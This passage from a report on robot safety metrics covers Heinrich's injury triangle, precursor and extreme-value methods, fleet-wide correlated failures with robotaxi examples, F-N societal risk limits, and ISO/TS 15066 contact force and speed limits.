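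The injuries at the top of Heinrich's triangle are also much less severe than many people assume. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) points out that a "major" injury was any case that went to an insurer or a state compensation official, while a minor one needed only first aid. Almost every recordable injury today would count as major. All 88 recordable injuries in the example fleet's human benchmark would therefore be at the top of the triangle, and the ratio can't predict how many of them would be amputations.

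### Evidence for and against a fixed ratio

Manuele looked for Heinrich's original data and couldn't find them. Heinrich's description of the data also changed between editions of his book. The 1931 edition states that all 330 accidents have the same cause, while the third edition describes them as accidents of the same kind involving the same person. Only the 1959 edition gives a sample size, of over 5,000 cases. At Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 of those would have been accidents that hurt nobody, and companies seldom kept files on such accidents. The ratio is also absurd for some hazards, since it implies that a construction worker who steps backwards through a hole in the tenth floor has a ten in eleven chance of escaping unhurt.

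In US injury statistics, the ratio of nonfatal cases to deaths depends heavily on the hazard. Transport incidents cause about one death for every 24 cases involving days away from work, while all other causes combined account for about one death for every 280. These ratios are approximate because the death and injury counts cover different workforces.

Some types of accident can also become more common while others become less common. *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) sorted 23,030 accidents into 36 types of hazard. The number of victims fell by about 49 a year, and nine of the 36 hazards accounted for nearly all of the decline. Among accidents that a robot could cause, contact with moving machine parts became less common, but more people got trapped between a machine and another object.

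Minor injuries have generally fallen faster than severe ones. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* reports that the US rate of nonfatal recordable incidents fell 51% over 15 years, while the death rate fell 25.5%. Manuele found a similar pattern in compensation claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. Employers may also have become less willing to report small injuries, which would exaggerate the difference. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) notes that large fatal accidents sometimes surprise industries whose counts of minor incidents have levelled off.

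*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) found no discernible association between recordable injury rates and deaths. This result is less decisive than it sounds. The paper gives its sample as 3.26 trillion working hours, about eleven years of work by the entire US workforce, but the data came from a collaboration with ten construction companies, so the true total is probably 3.26 billion. At the average US death rate, 3.26 billion hours would include about 54 deaths, and even a few times that number could be too few to reveal a moderate link.

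The best evidence for the triangle comes from US mines. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), a NIOSH study of more than 25,000 sites over 13 years, found that sites with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death. The link was weaker for milder incidents, and whether a triangle appeared depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity. Most of the sites were sand and gravel mines, according to Metroforensics' *The "Safety Triangle"* (2018), an interview with the researchers.

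A badly run mine may well have more accidents of every kind. An inspector can therefore use minor incidents to decide which mine to visit, even if preventing them would not prevent deaths. A regulator might likewise use them to compare warehouses, but they are a poor measure of whether one robot fleet has become safer.

### When bumps and crushes have different causes

Suppose the example fleet causes 300 minor incidents and two crushed hands a year. Of the minor incidents, 290 are bumps at aisle corners, where the robots detect people too late. The other ten are pinches that happen when an arm restarts while someone is reaching into a shelf, which is also how both hands are crushed.

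| Change | Minor incidents | Crushed hands predicted by a fixed ratio of 150 to 1 | Crushed hands actually expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| Half as many corner bumps | 155 | 1 | 2 |
| Half as many restarts | 295 | 2 | 1 |

Better sensing at corners would nearly halve the incident count without preventing any crushed hands. Fixing half the restarts would hardly change the count. An operator who predicted fewer crushed hands from the lower count could easily miss the mistake. Even if the fleet still crushed an average of two hands a year, it would have a 41% chance of crushing one or none the following year, which would seem to confirm the prediction.

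A fixed ratio based on human drivers overestimated severe harm from Waymo's driverless taxis, whose serious crashes fell further below the human rate than their injury crashes as a whole. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, about 10 of Waymo's 182 injury crashes would have been serious, but only about 3 were. If the human ratio applied, the chance of 3 or fewer would be under 1%. Waymo's large share of front-to-rear collisions, which tend to be milder, may explain part of the difference. A fixed ratio could instead underestimate severe harm from a heavy robot that rarely touches anyone.

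### Counting only incidents that could have been severe

The simplest improvement is to leave out incidents that could never have been severe. The ASSP study did this for seven multinational companies. The researchers read each incident's account and judged whether the same situation, if repeated, could realistically kill someone or cause a life-threatening or life-altering injury. They would count a foot broken by a forklift but not one broken by stepping on a rock in the car park.

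About 21% of the reported cases had severe potential, and the share ranged from 10% to 36% across companies. In a sample of 90 cases, failures of life-saving rules and programmes caused 42% of those with severe potential and none of the others.

This method works only if the people rating the incidents can tell what might have happened. The ASSP researchers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but people can agree and still be wrong. A better check is whether the ratings predict later injuries.

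Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, ran such a check on a related measure at utility and construction companies. Trained observers listed every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly the energy of an adult falling two metres. They noted whether each had a direct control, meaning a safeguard that still works when someone makes a mistake. For each extra percentage point of hazards with a direct control, a company had about 3% fewer serious injuries over the next four months. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to about 6%.

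The evidence is still limited. The companies had 106 serious injuries over 22 months, which suggests only about 19 in the four relevant months. The same analysis linked better safety briefings to a higher number of serious injuries, perhaps because companies with formal briefings also report more injuries. Bayona and colleagues stress that the correlations they found do not establish causation.

Robots would also need a different energy threshold. If a 129-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by a metre, it releases about 1,270 joules, which is below the limit but could still maim someone. A slow arm can crush a hand with far less energy because its motor keeps pushing.

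### Extrapolating from measured forces and near misses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses the largest values on record to estimate how often still larger ones will occur. For a robot fleet, it would work like this:

1. Record the peak force of every contact with a person.
2. Choose a high threshold and keep only the contacts above it.
3. Fit a curve to the amounts by which they exceed the threshold.
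4. Use the curve to find the chance of a force large enough to cause a severe injury, and multiply it by the number of contacts above the threshold.

The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

chance of exceeding the threshold by more than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how slowly the chance of very large values falls. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

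Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 contacts a year exceed 100 newtons, by 40 newtons on average, and that 400 newtons would break a bone. The fleet would break a bone about once in nine years if ξ is zero, and about six times in nine years if ξ is 0.14. A sample of 200 contacts is barely enough to tell these two values of ξ apart, so the estimated rate of broken bones is uncertain by at least a factor of six.

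The same method can use near misses. Time to collision is the time until a robot and a person would meet if neither changed speed or direction. Extrapolating it to zero estimates how often they will collide, but not how badly the person will be hurt.

Mild incidents can predict severe ones only if both come from the same process. In the earlier example, the forces in corner bumps can't be used to estimate the risk from an arm that restarts on someone's hand, so each cause needs its own curve. Conditions must also stay the same, which is doubtful after a software update. Traffic engineers have checked the method by filming near misses at intersections and comparing the crashes predicted from them with police records. The predictions are often roughly right, but with wide margins of error. Similar checks for robots working around people are hard to find.

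### Precursor analysis from nuclear power

Reactor cores melt too rarely for nuclear engineers to estimate risk from meltdowns alone. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators blocked the leak in time. A similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in 1979, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now routinely analyses such incidents. Its analysts take a real event, list the safeguards that remained, and estimate the chance that all of them would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million.

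A robot operator could do the same. Suppose that 40 times a year, an arm restarts while a worker's hand is in the shelf. The two remaining safeguards are a force limit that fails once in 100 times and the worker's reaction, which is too slow half the time.

crushed hands per year = 40 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.2

If the force limit fails independently of the fault that restarts the arm, the fleet would crush one hand every five years. But if that fault also disables the force limit one time in ten, the fleet would crush two hands a year. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on the list of safeguards and the estimates of how they fail together. Reactor core damage is too rare to check the nuclear estimates directly, but a robot builder can test the force limit by staging restarts with a dummy hand and counting how often it works.

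### A precursor model for humanoids

In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) proposes that humanoids estimate their own accident risk from warning signs. The data cover 126 events from research papers, industrial reports and online videos, and include 241 precursors such as a slipping foot or an unsteady grip. Falling onto a person was the most common type of accident, with 18 cases. In about 73% of accidents, at least two precursors overlapped within roughly a second.

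The model calculates the probability of an accident as:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m−b)))

Here m is the number of different kinds of precursor in a short window, q is how often they occur, and a, b and c are constants. With Wen's values, a slipping foot gives a probability of 12%. A sudden twist of the torso raises it to 46%, and a sideways shift in the centre of mass raises it to 81%. Above 70%, the robot cancels its next step and spreads its arms to regain balance.

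Nobody has yet tested the model on real incidents other than those used to build it. Wen demonstrates it in a simulation of one fall and claims no experimental validation. The data also include no operating hours and no slips that caused no accident, so they can't show how often a slip leads to one. If each robot in the example fleet slipped once an hour, a 12% risk per slip would mean 480,000 accidents a year. The model might help a robot decide when to take precautions, but its probabilities can't support a target rate.

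### What a fleet would have to log

To use any of these methods, an operator needs records of exposure as well as incidents:

- operating hours, and how often a robot comes within reach of a person
- the peak force, speed, load and body part for every contact
- the closest distance and time to collision for every near miss
- every fall, dropped load and protective stop, with the safeguards that worked or failed
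- the location, the task and the software version
- how severe the outcome could have been, as judged by someone who doesn't run the fleet

Sensors can collect much of this data, but a robot that mistakes a crouching worker for a box won't log a near miss with a person. The operator should therefore also review random samples of ordinary footage and ask staff what they have seen.

People may stop reporting incidents once their pay or contract depends on the count. Bayona and colleagues note that injury rates are prone to under-reporting, especially when companies tie them to incentives. The companies they studied recorded fewer than two first-aid cases for each recordable injury, whereas Heinrich's ratio implies 29. Either the ratio is far too high for these companies or most minor injuries went unrecorded.

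Automatic logging only partly solves this. A manager with a near-miss target can raise the force at which the software registers a contact, which lowers the count without reducing the number of actual contacts. A buyer would do better to set the target on injuries, require the operator to log and investigate minor incidents, and penalize missing records but not a high count.

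## Failures shared by a whole fleet, and limits on multiple deaths

Robots running the same model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so an operator that logs the software version with every incident may find that injuries in several warehouses had the same cause. Human mistakes are rarely connected in this way. If a picker misjudges a gap after a bad night's sleep, the company's other pickers are no more likely to misjudge one that day. People do share some causes of error, such as a heatwave or a badly written procedure, but they notice different things and react differently.

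### How fleets have failed together

Robots can fail together because of a blind spot in their shared model, a bad update, a network outage or an attack. Driverless taxis provide the clearest examples, since thousands already operate among the public.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles after its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the US road safety agency said every recalled vehicle had the fault, so the problem affected almost the entire fleet.

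A similar problem led California to bar Waymo from the state's freeways in November. Three of its cars had entered restricted construction zones on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), though another report gave 3,871. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

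Bad conditions can expose a shared weakness in many vehicles at once. On 18 November, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco (Campbell 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). In July, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

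The most sudden stoppage was in Wuhan, China, on the night of 31 March 2026, when over 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped working. Some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes, and some were afraid to get out in heavy traffic (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). The cause was still unclear nine days later. A network outage could have the same effect on any fleet that relies on a central computer.

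*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) shows that a local fault matters much less than a shared one. Its 96 robots pooled their experience to improve one shared model, which ran on cloud computers. Local faults occurred every 22 minutes on average, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to them because the other robots carried on working. A fault in the shared model or the cloud service could have affected all 96.

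An attacker could also use one weakness to cause many failures. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids, that could have let an attack spread from one robot to others nearby. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists as an open problem whether a tampered map or malicious update could make a whole fleet behave unsafely at once.

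These cases show that one fault can reach thousands of machines. They mostly involved stoppages and near misses, so they can't be used to estimate how often a shared failure would injure people.

### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose the example fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots causes an average of 40 injuries a year, all from unrelated mistakes. In about two thirds of years, the total would be between 34 and 46.

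Now suppose that unrelated mistakes cause only 30 injuries a year, but that once every ten years, on average, a bad update injures 100 people before anyone can stop the robots. The average is still 40 injuries a year, but the standard deviation rises from 6 to 32. In roughly nine years out of ten, this fleet would have about 30 injuries and look safer than the first one, but in a year with a bad update it would have about 130, far more than the human total of 88.

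Spare robots are little help against a shared failure. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which considers robots that would repair computers in space, gives an approximate formula:

share of time the fleet is available = (1 − q) × A

Here q is the probability of a failure that disables every robot, and A is the availability the fleet would have if robots failed only independently. With A at 99.95% and q at 0.1%, the fleet's overall availability is 99.85%. Adding robots can bring A closer to 100%, but it can't raise overall availability above 99.9%.

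### Why a thousand robots are not a thousand samples

The rule of three assumes that injuries are independent. By that rule, the example fleet would need 68 injury-free days to show that it matches the human rate of days-away cases, while a fleet of 100,000 robots would need only about 16 hours. But the larger fleet's trial would cover only one day's stock and weather, and probably one version of the software. If ice on the loading bay makes every robot misjudge its stopping distance, a trial in July won't reveal the fault, however many robots take part.

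For shared failures, calendar time matters more than robot-hours. To show with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once every ten years, an operator would need about 30 years without one, whatever the size of the fleet.

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview many people from the same village. Their usual correction, applied to robots, is:

effective number of robots = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

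Here n is the number of robots, and ρ is the correlation between any two robots' records over the same period, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. With 1,000 robots and a correlation of 0.01, the effective number of robots is 91. A year of the fleet's work would count as about 364,000 independent hours instead of 4 million.

A single robot's hours of operation may not be independent of each other either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row. Their model has two unknowns: the chance that a run of the software fails, and the chance that it fails if the previous run failed. The runs are independent if these two chances are equal.

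Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 aisle passes. If the errors are independent, the robot has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 passes without one. If each error instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another on the next pass, the chance of no errors in 3,000 passes rises to 22%, although the average error rate is the same.

Salako and Zhao also find that a clean record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is probably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a clean record may mean that the first cluster hasn't happened yet.

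### F-N curves and the British limit

An average death rate is the same whether ten people die in separate accidents or in one. Regulators of chemical plants also look at societal risk, the risk of events that harm many people at once. They plot it as an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people.

HSE treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The limit comes from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

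This limit is a single point, so applying it to smaller accidents requires a line through it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general formula:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

On a graph with logarithmic scales, C sets the height of the line and the slope is −α. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, used a slope of −1. With that slope, C is 50/5,000, or 0.01, and the limit for accidents that kill ten or more people is 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years.

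HSE seems to have treated "intolerable" risks less strictly than the word implies. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit. Under the withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to force companies to reduce a risk that was purely societal.

### The dispute over the slope

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2, it must be 100 times rarer. The Netherlands and Flanders use the steeper slope, according to *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, and their limits also start much lower.

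| Limit | Slope | 10 or more deaths | 50 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, extended from one point | −1 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| Flanders | −2 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 250,000 years | Once in 1 million years |
| Netherlands | −2 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years | Once in 10 million years |

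Large accidents can overwhelm emergency services and devastate a small community, and the Danish review gives these as practical reasons for extra caution. But it finds no specific argument for a slope of −2, and suggests that −1 would be reasonable for accidents with up to about three to five deaths.

O'Donnell, writing for HSE, reports little evidence that the public is averse to multiple deaths as such. People react more to dread, to blame, and to accidents that suggest more are coming. A robot's fatal error may be an accident of this last kind, because every other robot in the fleet may have the same fault. It would be reasonable to worry more about such an error than about an equally deadly accident with a purely local cause.

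Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to using such lines as limits, whatever their slope. Whether a system passes depends only on the worst point on its curve. For instance, a fleet that kills ten people once every 900 years fails the British limit, although it averages only 0.011 deaths a year. A fleet whose curve followed the line exactly from one death to 100 would just pass, while averaging 0.052 deaths a year, nearly five times as many.

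The second objection is that the lines give inconsistent answers. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example where C is 1. One system kills ten people once every ten years and another kills 100 people once every 100 years, so each is exactly at the limit when assessed alone. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles the limit, the pair reaches only 55% of it.

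Evans and Verlander would instead minimise average harm, using a measure of harm that can still give extra weight to large accidents. This is a better basis for choosing between two fleets. An F-N curve is also useful because it shows how the frequency of accidents varies with the number of deaths, which an average does not, and drawing one requires the operator to estimate how often a shared failure would kill many people.

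### The same robots in a larger fleet

At the human death rate, the example fleet would cause 0.066 deaths a year. Suppose, for illustration, that an invented share of one tenth of these deaths happen in accidents that kill ten people, perhaps because robots block the exits during a fire. Such accidents would occur 0.066 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.00066 times a year, or about once in 1,500 years. The British line allows 0.001 a year, so the fleet would pass.

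A fleet of 100,000 robots, each as safe as before, would have 0.066 such accidents a year, or one every 15 years, which is 66 times the limit. The largest fleet that could meet the limit would have about 1,500 robots.

This calculation assumes that a larger fleet has more accidents of the same size. A bad update could instead be as rare as in the smaller fleet but kill 1,000 people rather than ten. On the British line this makes no difference, because an accident 100 times as deadly must be 100 times rarer, so the larger fleet still exceeds the limit by a factor of 66. On the Dutch line, the larger fleet would exceed the limit by a factor of 6,600 if it had more accidents of the same size, and by a factor of 660,000 if it had equally rare but deadlier ones. Anyone who chooses the steeper Dutch line therefore needs to know whether a larger fleet would have more accidents or deadlier ones.

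The line also works badly for single deaths. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, extend it down to one death, where it allows one fatal accident every 100 years. The example fleet would exceed that sixfold, and so would 2,000 average American workers. Limits on individual risk are a better check on ordinary accidents.

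### Whether a limit for one site fits a dispersed fleet

HSE warns that its limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam. However, the hazard can be spread over a wide area. A "single major industrial activity" can be a pipeline across the country or a railway line that carries dangerous goods, provided the risk is assessed as a whole. A fleet under one company's control could arguably qualify.

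The main argument against applying the limit is that it penalises large fleets. If 100 companies each ran 1,000 robots with unrelated software, every company would meet the limit, but together they would have as many ten-death accidents as one fleet of 100,000. The larger fleet also does 100 times as much work as the example fleet, while a chemical plant's neighbours face its whole risk however much it produces. And a bad update that killed ten people in ten cities would not overwhelm any hospital.

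A fixed allowance for each company would be easy to exploit, because an operator could split its fleet among subsidiaries that all use the same model. Stanley and colleagues insist that societal risk must be added up across a whole site. For shared failures, the equivalent of the site is every robot running the same model, whoever owns it. It seems best to apply the British line to accidents within each warehouse and set a separate limit on shared failures for the company that builds the model. Scaling that limit with the number of robots would be too generous, since it would allow a fleet of 100,000 to kill ten people at once every ten years.

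### Keeping a fault from reaching every robot

**Staged updates.** An operator can install new software on a few robots first. Suppose a bad update injures someone every 1,000 robot-hours, and the operator needs a day after the first injury to trace the cause and withdraw the update. If all 1,000 robots have it, about 12 people will be hurt. If ten robots have it for the first week and 100 for the second, one or two people will probably be hurt.

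The first stage would still miss the fault 46% of the time, because ten robots work only about 770 hours in a week. The second stage would almost certainly catch it. Neither would catch a fault that appears only in winter. Staging also delays urgent repairs, so a fix for a security flaw may need a faster schedule.

Splitting the example fleet between two unrelated models would limit a bad update to 500 robots, but twice as many updates could go wrong. With the earlier figures, the average would stay at 40 injuries a year and the standard deviation would fall from 32 to 23. However, each model would accumulate test hours half as fast.

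Models from different suppliers may also be less varied than they look. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that AI agents built on the same base model can all fail on the same inputs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows mathematically that even different models can fail together if they react to one another. In a warehouse, one robot's sudden stop could make the robots behind it swerve, even if they came from different suppliers.

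The same concern applies to a safety monitor. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, recommends designing the monitor to fail in different situations from the model it supervises. Using different kinds of sensor helps, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) cautions that it can't remove every shared weakness. Thick smoke, for example, can blind both a camera and a laser scanner.

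**A fleet-wide stop.** Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay during the November storm. A warehouse operator also needs to be able to stop its whole fleet, but stopping is not always safe. The passengers in Wuhan were stranded in traffic, stopped robots could block a fire exit, and humanoids would fall if they lost power. A central stop command is also a shared weakness, since a fault or an attacker could trigger it. Each robot should be able to move clear and stop without a network connection, and the operator should be able to stop one building at a time.

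A permanent cap on fleet size would be the surest way to limit the harm from a shared failure, but it could lead to more deaths overall. If robots were half as deadly as human workers, a fleet of 100,000 would prevent about 3.3 deaths a year, and capping it at a few thousand would lose nearly all of that benefit. A temporary cap on each new model makes more sense. The regulator could raise it after each year without a shared failure, so that the fleet has worked through at least one winter and one holiday rush before it grows.

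## Contact force limits as an alternative to statistical targets

A fault that reaches every robot in a fleet does far less damage if none of the robots can hit or squeeze a person hard enough to injure them. Makers of robot arms that work beside people already limit the force of contact, so the frequency of contact matters less.

The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO moved them into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers the installation of industrial robots. An annex gives limits for 29 points on the body. The annex is only guidance, but the binding text refers to it and requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures. The standard excludes sites where the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025), so it can apply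 to the example warehouse but not to a home.

### Limits on force and pressure

A contact limit is the highest force or pressure a robot may exert on a given part of the body. Force is in newtons (N), and a 1-kilogram weight presses down with about 10 N. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the values for 12 regions, including these:

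| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 40 | 2 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 |

The effective mass is the share of the body's mass that takes part in the collision. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms but has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, because the upper arm and shoulder recoil with it.

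The force limits in the table apply to clamping, in which a robot traps a body part against something. In a brief impact, which lasts less than half a second and lets the body part recoil, the robot may exert twice the force, except on the head and face.

Pressure has a separate limit because a corner hurts more than a flat panel at the same force. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe how the two limits combine. For small contact areas, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area. Above a certain area, the force limit applies instead, and a larger surface no longer raises the permitted force.

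### How researchers measured pain

The pressure limits come mainly from an experiment at the University of Mainz. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports that researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body. A machine pressed a rounded plunger, 14 by 14 millimetres, against each point with slowly rising force. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the volunteers pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt.

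Volunteers' pain thresholds varied widely. On the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 N, but a tenth of volunteers felt pain at 9 N or less and another tenth only at 26 N or more. These values are far below the 65 N limit for the face because the plunger was small. An installer who checked only the force limit could approve a robot with a small, hard corner that would hurt almost everyone.

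The 12,047 measurements caused 16 bruises, about one in 750. If all of the example fleet's 80 contacts a year were this gentle, they would cause one small bruise roughly every nine years. Even 1,000 times as many contacts would cause only about 107 small bruises a year, few of which would need more than first aid. The main attraction of contact limits is that they keep injuries minor even when contact is frequent, although being bumped 160 times a year would still make work miserable for each of the 500 workers.

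The evidence for the force limits was weaker. Behrens and Pliske note that most of the original values were provisional. Between 2015 and 2019, their team at the Fraunhofer research institute and a university clinic tested groups totalling 110 volunteers, using a plunger for clamping and a padded or hard-faced pendulum for impacts. They did not test the neck muscle, because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions. DGUV reports in its *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that it has submitted the newer impact data to the standards committees, but the 2025 standard kept the old values.

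### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can't measure the force of a collision before it happens, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) set out the derivation in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They model the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring that represents the soft tissue.

As the robot pushes into the body part, the spring compresses. The force peaks when both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the spring holds an energy of F²/2k, where F is the force and k is the stiffness. Conservation of momentum shows how much of the robot's kinetic energy has gone into the spring:

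F² / 2k = ½ × μ × v²

μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, m_R is the robot's effective mass, and m_H is the body part's. The combination μ, called the reduced mass, is always smaller than either. Solving for the speed gives:

v = F / √(μ × k)

ISO/TS 15066 estimates m_R as half the mass of the robot's moving parts, plus the full mass of whatever it carries. Zanella and colleagues calculate 5.5 kilograms for a light arm, the Franka Emika Panda, without a gripper or load. If all 129 kilograms of Digit 5, a heavy humanoid, are counted as moving, its m_R is 64.5 kilograms.

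If the light arm strikes a forearm that can recoil, F is 320 N, k is 40,000 N/m and μ is 5.5 × 2 / 7.5, or 1.47 kg. The speed limit is 320 / √(1.47 × 40,000), or 1.32 m/s. If the forearm is against a shelf, F falls to 160 N, and the robot's full effective mass replaces μ because the forearm can't move away.

| Speed limit (metres per second) | Light arm | Heavy humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Forearm, free to recoil | 1.32 | 1.15 |
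| Forearm, clamped | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Face, free to recoil | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Face, clamped | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The humanoid's extra weight makes little difference when the body part can recoil, because the lighter of the two masses largely determines the reduced mass μ, but it makes a large difference when the body part is clamped. This is a serious drawback because clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park et al., 2019).

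### Where the calculation can go wrong

The speed limits in the clamped rows are stricter than those from the standard's method. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but still calculates the speed as if the body part could recoil. For the humanoid and the forearm, that would permit a speed of 0.57 metres per second instead of 0.10. At 0.57 metres per second, the model predicts a force of over 900 N on a trapped forearm, nearly six times the limit. The standard's method is much less wrong for light robot arms, which are what most people use it for.

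The definition of clamping is also ambiguous. Suppose a robot arm pins someone's hand, detects the contact and pulls back at once. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) shows that this counts as clamping under one definition, because the hand could not move, but as a brief impact under another. Two installers could therefore assess the same robot against limits that differ by a factor of two.

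The robot's effective mass is also an estimate. It depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact, and the simple formula usually overestimates it, which errs toward caution, but sometimes underestimates it. The derivation also ignores the force from the motors, so even a slow arm can exceed the limit if it keeps pushing after contact.

Finally, v includes the person's own speed. If a picker walks face-first into a stationary arm at 1.5 metres per second, the contact exceeds the face limit tenfold, and slowing the robot can't prevent that.

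Measurement can catch some of these errors. Hartmann and colleagues note that installers rely on experience to choose which points to test. This works for an arm that repeats one path, because it can trap a hand in only a limited number of places. A robot running a learned policy may take a path nobody has measured, so its controller has to enforce the force limit everywhere.

### Pain, injury and people outside the tests

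Pain usually starts well before injury, so some engineers think that limits based on the onset of pain restrict force too much, an objection reported in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016). In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) measured both the onset of pain and the most pain that 40 healthy men could bear. A limit between the two would let robots move faster than a limit at the onset of pain.

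A contact force limit based on injury rather than pain would be hard to justify without better data on mild injuries. Zanella and colleagues explain that most injury thresholds come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little evidence of when a living person begins to bruise. For healthy adults, the pain threshold is a cautious substitute.

The limits may not be cautious for people other than healthy adults. DGUV warns that the Mainz results don't readily transfer to sick people, and the study included no children. A blow at the height of an adult's thigh, where the limit is 220 N, can hit a toddler in the face, where the limit is 65 N even for adults.

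The limits also assume a fairly blunt surface. In a worked example, SafeWork NSW's *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022) rates the severity of a collision with a robot arm at 2 out of 3, and with a sharp-edged tool at 3. Padding the tool lowers its rating to 1. Padding suits a robot with one fixed tool, but a robot running a learned policy to tidy a kitchen may pick up a sponge and then a knife. A hot pan can also burn someone without pressing on them.

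ISO (2020) published separate test methods for collisions, surface temperature and stability in personal care robots. It advised caution because few laboratories had tried the methods, and none had formally compared results.

Speed limits on a robot's arms do not address falls. The forearm limit allows a brief impact to transfer 1.28 joules into the tissue. A toppling Digit 5 could release about a thousand times as much energy, though only part of it would go into the person.

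### What remains statistical

Replacing a statistical target with a contact force limit still leaves questions about frequency. For example, the robot must keep to its speed limit, and whether it does depends on the reliability of the safety function that enforces the limit.

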